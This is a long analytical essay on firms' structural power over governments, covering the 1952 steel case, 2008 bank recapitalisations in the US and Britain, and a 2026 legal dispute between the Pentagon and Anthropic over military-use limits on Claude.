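Refusing to buy from a firm costs the government even less. Jackson observed that Congress may decide how to spend the money it raises for military supplies. A company has rights under a signed contract but generally has no property right in a future one. Losing government customers could do as much damage as a seizure to a firm that depends on them, and the Fifth Amendment would often not entitle the firm to any compensation.

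Congress has also granted presidents many powers in advance. In 1939 the Attorney General listed 99 statutes that granted emergency or wartime powers. One law that Truman did not use, the Selective Service Act of 1948, allowed the government to place compulsory orders with a factory and seize it if it did not comply. If he had been able to rely on that law, he would have been in Jackson's first category, and the steel companies would probably have lost. Their victory depended on Truman's choice of a method that Congress had rejected.

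Investment treaties can sometimes protect companies more broadly than a constitution does, because they often cover harm short of outright seizure. According to *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine*, a case record kept by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, Tokios Tokelės complained mainly of inspections, lawsuits and frozen assets, and its claims included "indirect expropriation". A Ukrainian printer with the same complaint and no Lithuanian parent would have had only the Ukrainian courts. The treaty got the company a hearing, but the tribunal eventually decided in Ukraine's favour.

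## Bank rescues in 2008: dependence on the home market in the United States and Britain

In October 2008 the American and British governments wanted their largest banks, even the healthy ones, to take public capital. Neither planned to seize a healthy bank, so both had to rely on persuasion and pressure. All nine banks that the US Treasury approached accepted. HSBC, the strongest bank in Britain, refused, and the British government's industry-wide plan failed as a result.

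Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, attribute the difference between the American and British rescues to where the banks earned their money. The large American banks depended on the United States for most of their future income, so they could not defy American regulators, whereas HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain and could say no to the British government.

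Their argument is about structural power, the influence a company has because a government needs its investment, whether or not the company lobbies. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, a later post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Culpepper wrote that the dependence is mutual. The American state needs its big banks, but those banks make most of their money in the United States and need American authorities to leave them alone.

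### Why the healthy banks mattered

Lehman Brothers, a Wall Street investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, and banks were afraid to lend to one another. One measure of that fear is the gap between the rate banks charge each other for one-month loans and the expected overnight rate. SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the inspector general for the American bailout fund, puts the gap at 0.06 or 0.07 percentage points in April 2007 and 3.41 points on 13 October 2008.

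Congress approved a $700 billion fund on 3 October, which the Treasury had first meant to spend on bad mortgage assets. Officials soon decided to buy bank shares instead. Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the scheme at the Treasury, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that even a test auction of mortgage assets would probably have had to wait until December. A dollar of new capital could also support $8 to $12 of lending.

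If the government had bought shares only in weak banks, lenders would have taken a bank's acceptance as a sign that it was in trouble and pulled their money out, so weak banks would have put off asking for help. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told SIGTARP that officials treated the nine banks alike to avoid marking any one of them as weak.

The strong banks had little to gain from this arrangement. They would take on a new shareholder and new conditions mainly to keep lenders from singling out their weaker competitors. They also had great influence over whether it worked, because if the strongest bank publicly declined, lenders would wonder whether the banks that had accepted were in trouble.

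### Nine signatures in one afternoon

Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, called the heads of the nine banks on 12 October and asked them to come to Washington the next day. The meeting began at 3 p.m., and by 6.25 p.m. all nine had signed. CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009) describes the paperwork as a one-page form for each bank, with its name and the amount filled in by hand.

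The amounts came mostly from a formula under which each bank would get 1% to 3% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how likely they are to lose value), up to $25 billion. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo got $25 billion each; Bank of America, $15 billion; Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, $10 billion each; Bank of New York Mellon, $3 billion; and State Street, $2 billion.

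The Treasury had no legal power to make a bank accept an investment, as Jester and colleagues acknowledge. But the banks' regulators had plenty of power over them, and the notes that officials prepared for Paulson relied on it. He was to tell any banker who found the capital unappealing that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". The notes also included a warning that a bank that opted out would be "vulnerable and exposed".

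The notes were a draft, and accounts of the meeting differ. Paulson told SIGTARP that, if necessary, the government would have made clear to the bankers that they had no choice. One banker came away with that impression, but a regulator who was there said officials had not forced anyone. Another told his board that it could take all the time it wanted but the government would still expect a signed agreement by the end of the day.

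Several of the banks had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the regulators in the room. Wells Fargo had received approval the day before to buy Wachovia, a large bank close to default. Bank of America was waiting for approval to buy Merrill Lynch, which it received six weeks later. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had recently become bank holding companies, which let them borrow from the Federal Reserve. No other country's government could have given the banks these approvals or access to Federal Reserve loans.

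Officials made a more explicit threat in December. Kenneth Lewis, who ran Bank of America, told them that Merrill's losses were growing and that he might abandon the purchase. Paulson later testified that he had told Lewis the Federal Reserve could remove the bank's management and board if it withdrew. Bernanke denied making any such threat. Bank of America went ahead with the purchase and received another $20 billion. Lewis said he had independently concluded that the deal was in shareholders' interest. That is possible, since the bank's own lawyers could not promise that it would win the lawsuit that would follow if it withdrew. Still, the threat shows how far a regulator's power over a domestic bank can go, because Paulson could tell Lewis that he might lose his job without anyone having to seize the bank.

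### Britain without HSBC

The British government also preferred to recapitalise the whole industry, and it too had a bank, HSBC, that did not need the money. According to Culpepper and Reinke, HSBC had bargaining power with the government because Britain was a fairly small part of its business, and its importance to the British economy mattered little. This differs from the usual idea that a bank is powerful when its home country cannot do without it. Several American banks were at least as important to their home economy as HSBC was to Britain's, and they gave in.

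After HSBC refused, the scheme became a rescue for banks in trouble. Retail Banker International reports that the state put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (now NatWest) and ended up with 84.4% of it. The state also put £20.3 billion into Lloyds. Barclays, like HSBC, declined the government's capital, and raised money from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi instead. This suggests that a bank could also avoid a state rescue by finding capital elsewhere, which an explanation based only on home revenue doesn't account for.

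The United States fared better financially than Britain. Jester and colleagues report that the United States committed $250 billion through its direct bank programmes and received $275 billion in repayments, dividends and warrants. They were defending their own scheme, but the surplus was real. Britain lost about £10.5 billion on RBS after recovering £35 billion through sales, dividends and fees, according to a ministerial statement of June 2025 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). It gained £0.9 billion on Lloyds, which returned £21.2 billion.

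| | Put in | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, direct bank programmes | $250bn | $275bn | $25bn gain |
| Britain, RBS | £45.5bn | £35bn | £10.5bn loss |
| Britain, Lloyds | £20.3bn | £21.2bn | £0.9bn gain |

Culpepper and Reinke argue that the American government's leverage let taxpayers share in the gains from the rescue. Healthy banks would recover, and the Treasury held warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The warrants covered shares worth 15% of the Treasury's investment, so if a bank's share price doubled, the Treasury would gain 15% of its investment on top of its dividends.

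That explains some of the American profit, but HSBC's absence accounts for only a modest part of the British loss. If HSBC had taken $25 billion, the American maximum, on American terms and repaid it after a year, and its share price had doubled, the state would have earned $1.25 billion in dividends and $3.75 billion on the warrants. The total of $5 billion, or about £3 billion at the exchange rate of the time, is less than a third of what Britain lost on RBS. Most of the loss came from the state paying too much for a very weak bank.

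### A threat to future income

The American banks gave in to protect future income, unlike Vernon's mining companies, which gave in because of money they had already spent. Regulators could delay the banks' mergers, demand more capital or examine them more strictly for years to come, and the banks could not replace their American business with business elsewhere.

A small calculation illustrates how this works. Say a bank earns π a year, a share h of it at home, and an annoyed regulator could reduce its home profits by a fraction d every year. If investors discount future profits at a rate r, refusing the government costs the bank

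h × d × π / r.

The bank refuses if its loss from refusing is less than c, the cost of accepting. With invented figures of π = 10, d = 5%, r = 10% and c = 2, a bank that earns 80% of its profits at home would lose 4 by refusing, so it accepts. A bank that earns 20% at home would lose only 1, so it refuses. The dividing line is a home share of 40%. Both banks could have the same number of branches and the same amount invested in buildings.

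Sunk investment still plays a part, since a bank's branches and customer relationships are expensive to build and hard to move. HSBC had sunk money in Britain too when it bought Midland Bank, one of the country's largest, in 1992, but its much bigger business elsewhere protected it. This fits the alternatives prediction, though HSBC did not have to leave Britain or even threaten to, because most of its income was out of the British government's reach.

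The case fits the model's timing prediction less well. American banks had been sinking money into their home market for generations, but the Treasury offered them cheap capital because it needed their cooperation quickly. The Treasury's leverage also did not depend on any recent investment, since a firm that repeatedly needs the same regulator's permission is exposed for as long as it stays in business.

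### The banks' condition and the terms on offer

The most obvious objection is that American banks accepted because they were in worse shape than HSBC, which is certainly true of some of them. Paulson publicly called the nine banks healthy but told SIGTARP of a fear that one of them was about to fail. Merrill Lynch had lost money for several quarters in a row, and days before the meeting a rating agency had put Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on watch for a possible downgrade. Citigroup and Bank of America needed more help within months.

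Culpepper and Reinke make a narrower claim, that no healthy large bank in the American market could credibly defy its regulators. JPMorgan Chase, which was in fairly good condition, is the closest match for HSBC. Wells Fargo was also sound, but it was acquiring Wachovia. The comparison therefore answers the objection reasonably well, but it sets HSBC against only one or two healthy American banks of comparable size.

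The difference between the American and British terms is harder to dismiss. The American preferred shares paid the government 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. Jester and colleagues say they deliberately set the rate below the market's, and let banks keep paying dividends to their shareholders, because they could not force any bank to take part. Goldman Sachs had agreed in September to pay Warren Buffett 10% on similar shares. Some of the bankers at the Treasury meeting called the government's funds "cheap money", according to an executive whom SIGTARP interviewed. Britain charged 12% on its preference shares and barred participating banks from paying ordinary dividends until they had bought the shares back.

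In the calculation above, better terms reduce c. If c falls from 2 to 0.5, the dividing line drops from a home share of 40% to 10%, and even the bank with a fifth of its profits at home accepts. American banks had both a high home share and a low cost of accepting, and HSBC had neither, so comparing the two countries alone can't separate the effect of home share from the effect of cost. Some evidence suggests that the terms were not the only reason the American banks accepted. Eight of the nine had repaid the government by December 2009, although the 5% rate would have lasted until 2013. Banks that only wanted cheap money would probably have kept it longer, though repaying also let them show that they were healthy.

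### Rival explanations from Europe

Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, offers a different account, based on how well a country's banks organised. Woll compared two pairs of similar countries. French banks held daily talks with one another and their regulators, and the major banks all accepted capital together. German banks belonged to three groups with little solidarity, and their cooperation broke down when the head of Deutsche Bank spoke of being ashamed to take public money. Danish banks paid into a joint fund, while Ireland's banks never acted as a group and the state bore the cost. By 2011 the rescues had earned France 0.1% of its national income and Denmark 0.3%, but cost Germany 0.7% and Ireland 22.3%.

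In Woll's account, banks could exercise structural power by doing nothing, because if they could not agree on a joint plan, the government had to step in before the financial system collapsed. This explains the French and Danish results better than a bank's foreign income does. France had several large banks active in global markets, and they still accepted a first round of government support, though the healthier ones refused a second in 2009. Woll's account is weaker on the contrast between JPMorgan and HSBC. The American banks had little collective organisation, and the Treasury organised them by bringing them together for an afternoon.

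Kalaitzake (2022) objects in *Structural Power without the Structure* that explaining why rescues differed can obscure the fact that governments everywhere favoured finance because their economies depended on it. The American case gives this objection some support. The Treasury used its leverage to make banks accept a subsidy, and it went easy on their dividends and pay. Getting banks to take money on favourable terms is a modest test of power, so the case is weak evidence of whether they would have given in to a demand that seriously hurt them.

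A government may also hold back because it wants its banks to be big abroad. Massoc (2021), in *Banks' Structural Power and States' Choices Over What Structurally Matters*, studied parliamentary debates in France, Germany and Spain between 2010 and 2020 and found that finance ministers defended their large banks as instruments of national power in global markets, while members of parliament cared more about loans to businesses at home. When France designed a special tax on banks in the early 2010s, its finance ministry secured a version that taxed lending to small firms and spared the big banks' trading. Foreign business can therefore give a firm income that its home government cannot easily touch, and give that government a reason to protect the firm.

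### Measuring dependence on the home state

The comparison suggests asking what share of any firm's revenue, capital and permissions depends on its home state. Revenue is the easiest to measure, because large companies usually report sales or profits by region. But foreign revenue protects a firm only if the home government cannot cut it off, as it sometimes can with export controls. Britain had no comparable power over HSBC's business in Hong Kong.

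Foreign capital can reduce a firm's dependence on its home government even when all its customers are at home. Morgan Stanley secured about $9 billion from the Japanese bank Mitsubishi in the weeks around the Treasury meeting, and Barclays raised money from investors in the Gulf. The relevant figure is how much the firm could raise if its government stopped helping or told domestic investors not to invest.

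Dependence on permissions is harder to express as a percentage than dependence on revenue, since a single missing licence can close an entire business. The best approach is probably to list the approvals a firm needs from its home state and estimate how much income it would lose without each one. By this measure, HSBC might have looked more dependent on Britain than it did by revenue, because British regulators supervised the whole group from London. But HSBC had moved its head office there from Hong Kong only in 1993, and it could have moved again.

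## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude

Anthropic is an American frontier AI firm whose main product is the Claude family of AI models. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Within a week the Pentagon had also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that buying from it endangers national security. No administration had ever given an American firm this designation.

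The dispute was over the terms controlling how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Losing the Pentagon's business would have been a fairly modest loss for Anthropic, but the Pentagon was also part of its home government, which had powers that no ordinary customer has.

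### Two years of good relations

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which it obtained through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

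Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms permitted offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited the two uses that later led to the dispute. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon granted the clearance and signed the $200 million agreement with the limits in place.

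### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon.

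Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the existing statutes, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out those uses. Amodei also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

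On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI purchase contract, including those with companies that had never worked for the Pentagon. By then the dispute was becoming public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on democratic governments' use of AI, and he gave an interview to the *New York Times* in February. Press reports quoted Hegseth saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

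### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

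Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before anyone else's. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The original Act also let presidents requisition property, which Truman's lawyers dismissed as too slow in the steel dispute. Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

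It is unclear whether the Act would have worked against Anthropic. It is suited to making a factory serve the government ahead of other customers, but Anthropic was willing to serve the Pentagon and objected only to the terms. Federal rules under the Act allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. The government could have replied that the policy was not regularly established, because the company had already negotiated a special version for defence work. No court had to decide, because the government never carried out the threat.

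On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

### Three orders and two laws

Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every agency to stop using Claude immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

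The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael finished on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Michael's main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk grew when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and grew again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

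Hegseth had used two laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare. The newer one, section 4713, comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing, which the D.C. Circuit describes in detail in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
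|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Kind of harm | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same acts, plus extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Main safeguards | A written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and a report to Congress discussing them | The same written finding, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can wait if the need is urgent |
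| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |

For the reason given in the last row of the table, Anthropic had to go to two courts. On 9 March it sued in a federal district court in California over the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders, and asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the exclusion under section 4713.

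### The ruling in California

Judge Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim by summary judgment, without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Anthropic lost one notable claim, that the president's order violated the separation of powers under the rule in the steel case.

On section 3252, she held that Congress wrote the law to address covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a company arguing openly about its contract is neither covert nor an adversary. The Pentagon had also abandoned its main technical argument. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, he wrote only about the risk that a future model might contain something harmful.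 The Pentagon tests each new model before deciding whether to install it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so Anthropic differed from other developers only in that officials did not trust it.

Lin also found procedural faults. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the one in the record came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

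Anthropic's First Amendment claim was that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found that both orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal, that Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance", and that the Pentagon's memo listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons for distrusting it. The government had accepted the two limits for two years without seeing a security risk in them.

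She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk, because officials had not shown that there was an emergency.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

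The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models. Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The majority held that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would work as needed, and that the 2018 act covers this risk.

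Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. On the free speech claim, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the oral argument in May, she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued in dissent that Anthropic did meet the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably an error for "did not", since the majority held that Anthropic met the definition and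 she had sounded doubtful of that in May.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier also criticizes the majority for taking the meaning of key words from a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The full court had not acted by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

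### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts could both be right about their statutes, because the 2018 act's terms, "any person" and "manipulate", are broader than the other statute's "an adversary" and "subvert". A company that openly builds refusals into its product might fall under the 2018 act without being a saboteur.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Michael's "very close" email complicates both accounts. It is hard to believe that he thought Anthropic a dangerous saboteur while trying to sign a contract with it. But the email also suggests that accepting the Pentagon's terms might have settled the matter despite the company's public statements, which supports the D.C. Circuit majority's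 account. Lin's answer was that the two things happened in parallel, and that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. Her account seems to me to fit the two social media posts better, since they dwell on Anthropic's ideology, but it fits Michael's emails less well.

The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The refusals that the government cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The majority's best evidence, that Anthropic trains refusals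 into its models, also applies to other AI suppliers. The two contractual limits were specific to Anthropic, but they could not make Claude stop working.

Lin's due process analysis relied on an 18 August ruling by the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of Chinese military companies, and the court held that Hesai should first have had notice and a chance to respond. Five weeks later the same court accepted notice after the fact for Anthropic. The two cases arose under different laws, and section 4713 expressly allows an agency to delay notice when the need is urgent. Even so, Anthropic, an American company, received no more procedural protection than a Chinese company had.

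### The military's case and the supplier's

An army that builds an AI model into its planning needs to know that the model will work in a crisis. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on that call. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument against letting Anthropic set these limits, since Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove politicians who get it wrong but can't remove Amodei.

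This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but a much weaker one for stopping the Treasury from using Claude, or a defence contractor from using it for non-defence work.

Anthropic's case starts from contracts being voluntary. The company knew its model's weaknesses better than the Pentagon did, said openly which uses it would not support, and offered to leave in an orderly way. If the government can give such a supplier the same label as a foreign saboteur, other suppliers will keep their doubts to themselves. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. The weak point in Anthropic's case is that only a few companies make models this capable. If all of them insisted on the same limits, they would in effect be setting military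 policy.

### A customer's refusal and a sovereign's penalty

American courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it acts as a sovereign. A public body can, within limits, weigh its contractors' speech against its need to get work done. Lin held that this lenient test did not apply because the orders against Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract. She also found that Anthropic would win even under that test. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

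| Measure | Customer or sovereign? | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon buys from another company | Customer | Lawful, and never in dispute |
| Pentagon bars Claude from its systems, including through subcontractors (section 4713) | A customer's choice, with a public security finding attached | D.C. Circuit upheld it; rehearing petition pending |
| Designation under section 3252 | The same | Lin ruled it unlawful |
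| Trump's ban on use by every agency | Sovereign, according to Lin | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Sovereign | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government conceded it had no basis in statute |
| Compulsory supply under the Defense Production Act | Sovereign | Threat only |

The section 4713 exclusion is the hard case because it combines a buyer's choice with a government power. A buyer may reasonably tell its contractors which components to leave out of the products it is paying for, just as an airline can refuse engines with a certain part. Unlike the government, though, an airline can't issue an official finding that the part's maker endangers the nation.

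The difference in money was large. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Let a be what the firm loses when the government stops buying, s the further loss from the penalties, and q the chance that courts lift the penalties in time. The expected cost of refusing is

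a + (1 − q) × s.

If a is $0.1 billion and s is $2 billion, a low reading of "multiple billions", refusing costs the firm $2.1 billion when it has no chance of help from the courts (q = 0) and $0.3 billion when q is 0.9. Lin's first order came 27 days after the social media posts, soon enough to matter, though the D.C. Circuit left part of the penalty in place.

The steel companies were protected because they owned the mills, whereas Anthropic was protected largely by its right to criticise the government without retaliation, which Lin enforced.

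### Who was locked in

In Vernon's model the company is the side that can't leave, but in this dispute the Pentagon was at least as stuck. It had spent two years building Claude into its systems, and contractors had built it into products they sold to the government. Although officials were calling Anthropic a danger to the country, Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months for the switch away from Claude, and Hegseth ordered the company to keep supplying the Pentagon in the meantime. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

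This is less contradictory than it sounds, since a buyer has more to fear from a supplier it depends on heavily. It does show that Anthropic had some leverage for at least a few months. The company gave up that leverage by offering to help with the handover, so the Pentagon never faced the sudden loss of a tool it was using. If Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude during a military operation, the Pentagon's case in court would have been much stronger.

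Anthropic had little money tied up in its relationship with the Pentagon. It had put time into the clearance and effort into Claude Gov, but it could still sell Claude to everyone else. The lock-in that could have hurt it came through its private customers. Many of them also worked for the government, and Hegseth's order would have forced them to choose between that work and Anthropic.

The dispute weakly supports the timing prediction. The Pentagon did tighten its terms after Anthropic had done the work of qualifying as a defence supplier. But it made the same demand of every AI company, including newcomers that had invested nothing, and did so after a policy change under Hegseth. The policy change explains the tightening better than sunk investment does.

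### Rival suppliers

Within hours of Hegseth's order, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. This part of the case fits the model's prediction about alternatives well, because Hegseth could hardly have issued his ultimatum if no other company had been willing to replace Anthropic. The six-month phase-out shows, however, that the replacement was not immediate.

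The terms that Anthropic's rivals accepted are less certain. Hegseth said that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns, and his January instruction required "any lawful use" in every AI contract. But the OpenAI deal apparently came with some safeguards. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed its "safety layer" as "safety theater". A competitor's angry memo is poor evidence of how strong the safeguards were, but it does suggest that OpenAI also wanted some limits and found a form that the Pentagon would accept.

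The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had rival suppliers, but that doesn't explain the penalties, since a buyer with good alternatives can simply switch. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, and that the intended audience was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. On that reading, the penalties protected the Pentagon's alternatives. Competition helps a government only if the competitors don't all insist on the same terms, and punishing one company that holds out makes the next less likely to.

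### Claimed losses and outside support

Anthropic told the Northern District of California that it expected to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

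These are Anthropic's own estimates, and the government cited reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because her order had suspended most of the measures by then. Her point is fair, but it also means nobody has observed what the full penalties would have cost.

The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity, although neither company filed in its own name. One brief, from Thayer, supported the government.

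Anthropic lost in Washington despite fifteen supporting briefs, so the prediction about allies does poorly there. Outside support counted for more in California. Lin cited the trade associations and a brief by 38 people who work on AI as evidence that the government's actions discouraged others from speaking. The associations had described cancelled contracts and members afraid of similar treatment. These allies helped by giving a judge evidence, but they had no direct power over the Pentagon. Kennecott's allies in the Chilean copper dispute had included lenders and a foreign government, which could harm Chile's interests directly. Some of Anthropic's supporters also had their own interests at stake. After the September ruling, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic, warned of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic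 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

### Excluded and still in demand

The model's escalation prediction fails in this case. The government never asked for a tax or a shareholding. It threatened both to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and to exclude the company, and three days later it chose exclusion. This is close to the opposite of seizure, because a state that nationalises an asset wants what the asset produces.

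The technology prediction has a more mixed record. Claude's quality did not prevent the designation, but it kept officials interested in working with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced that it would provide a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court.

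## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

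Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's measures in two courts at the time, but those measures mostly threatened its business with the government and government contractors. An export order can stop a firm from selling a product to anyone abroad, and no foreign host in Vernon's model has a comparable power.

### A voluntary system

The government had started arranging to test new models before their release. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar arrangements.

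On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

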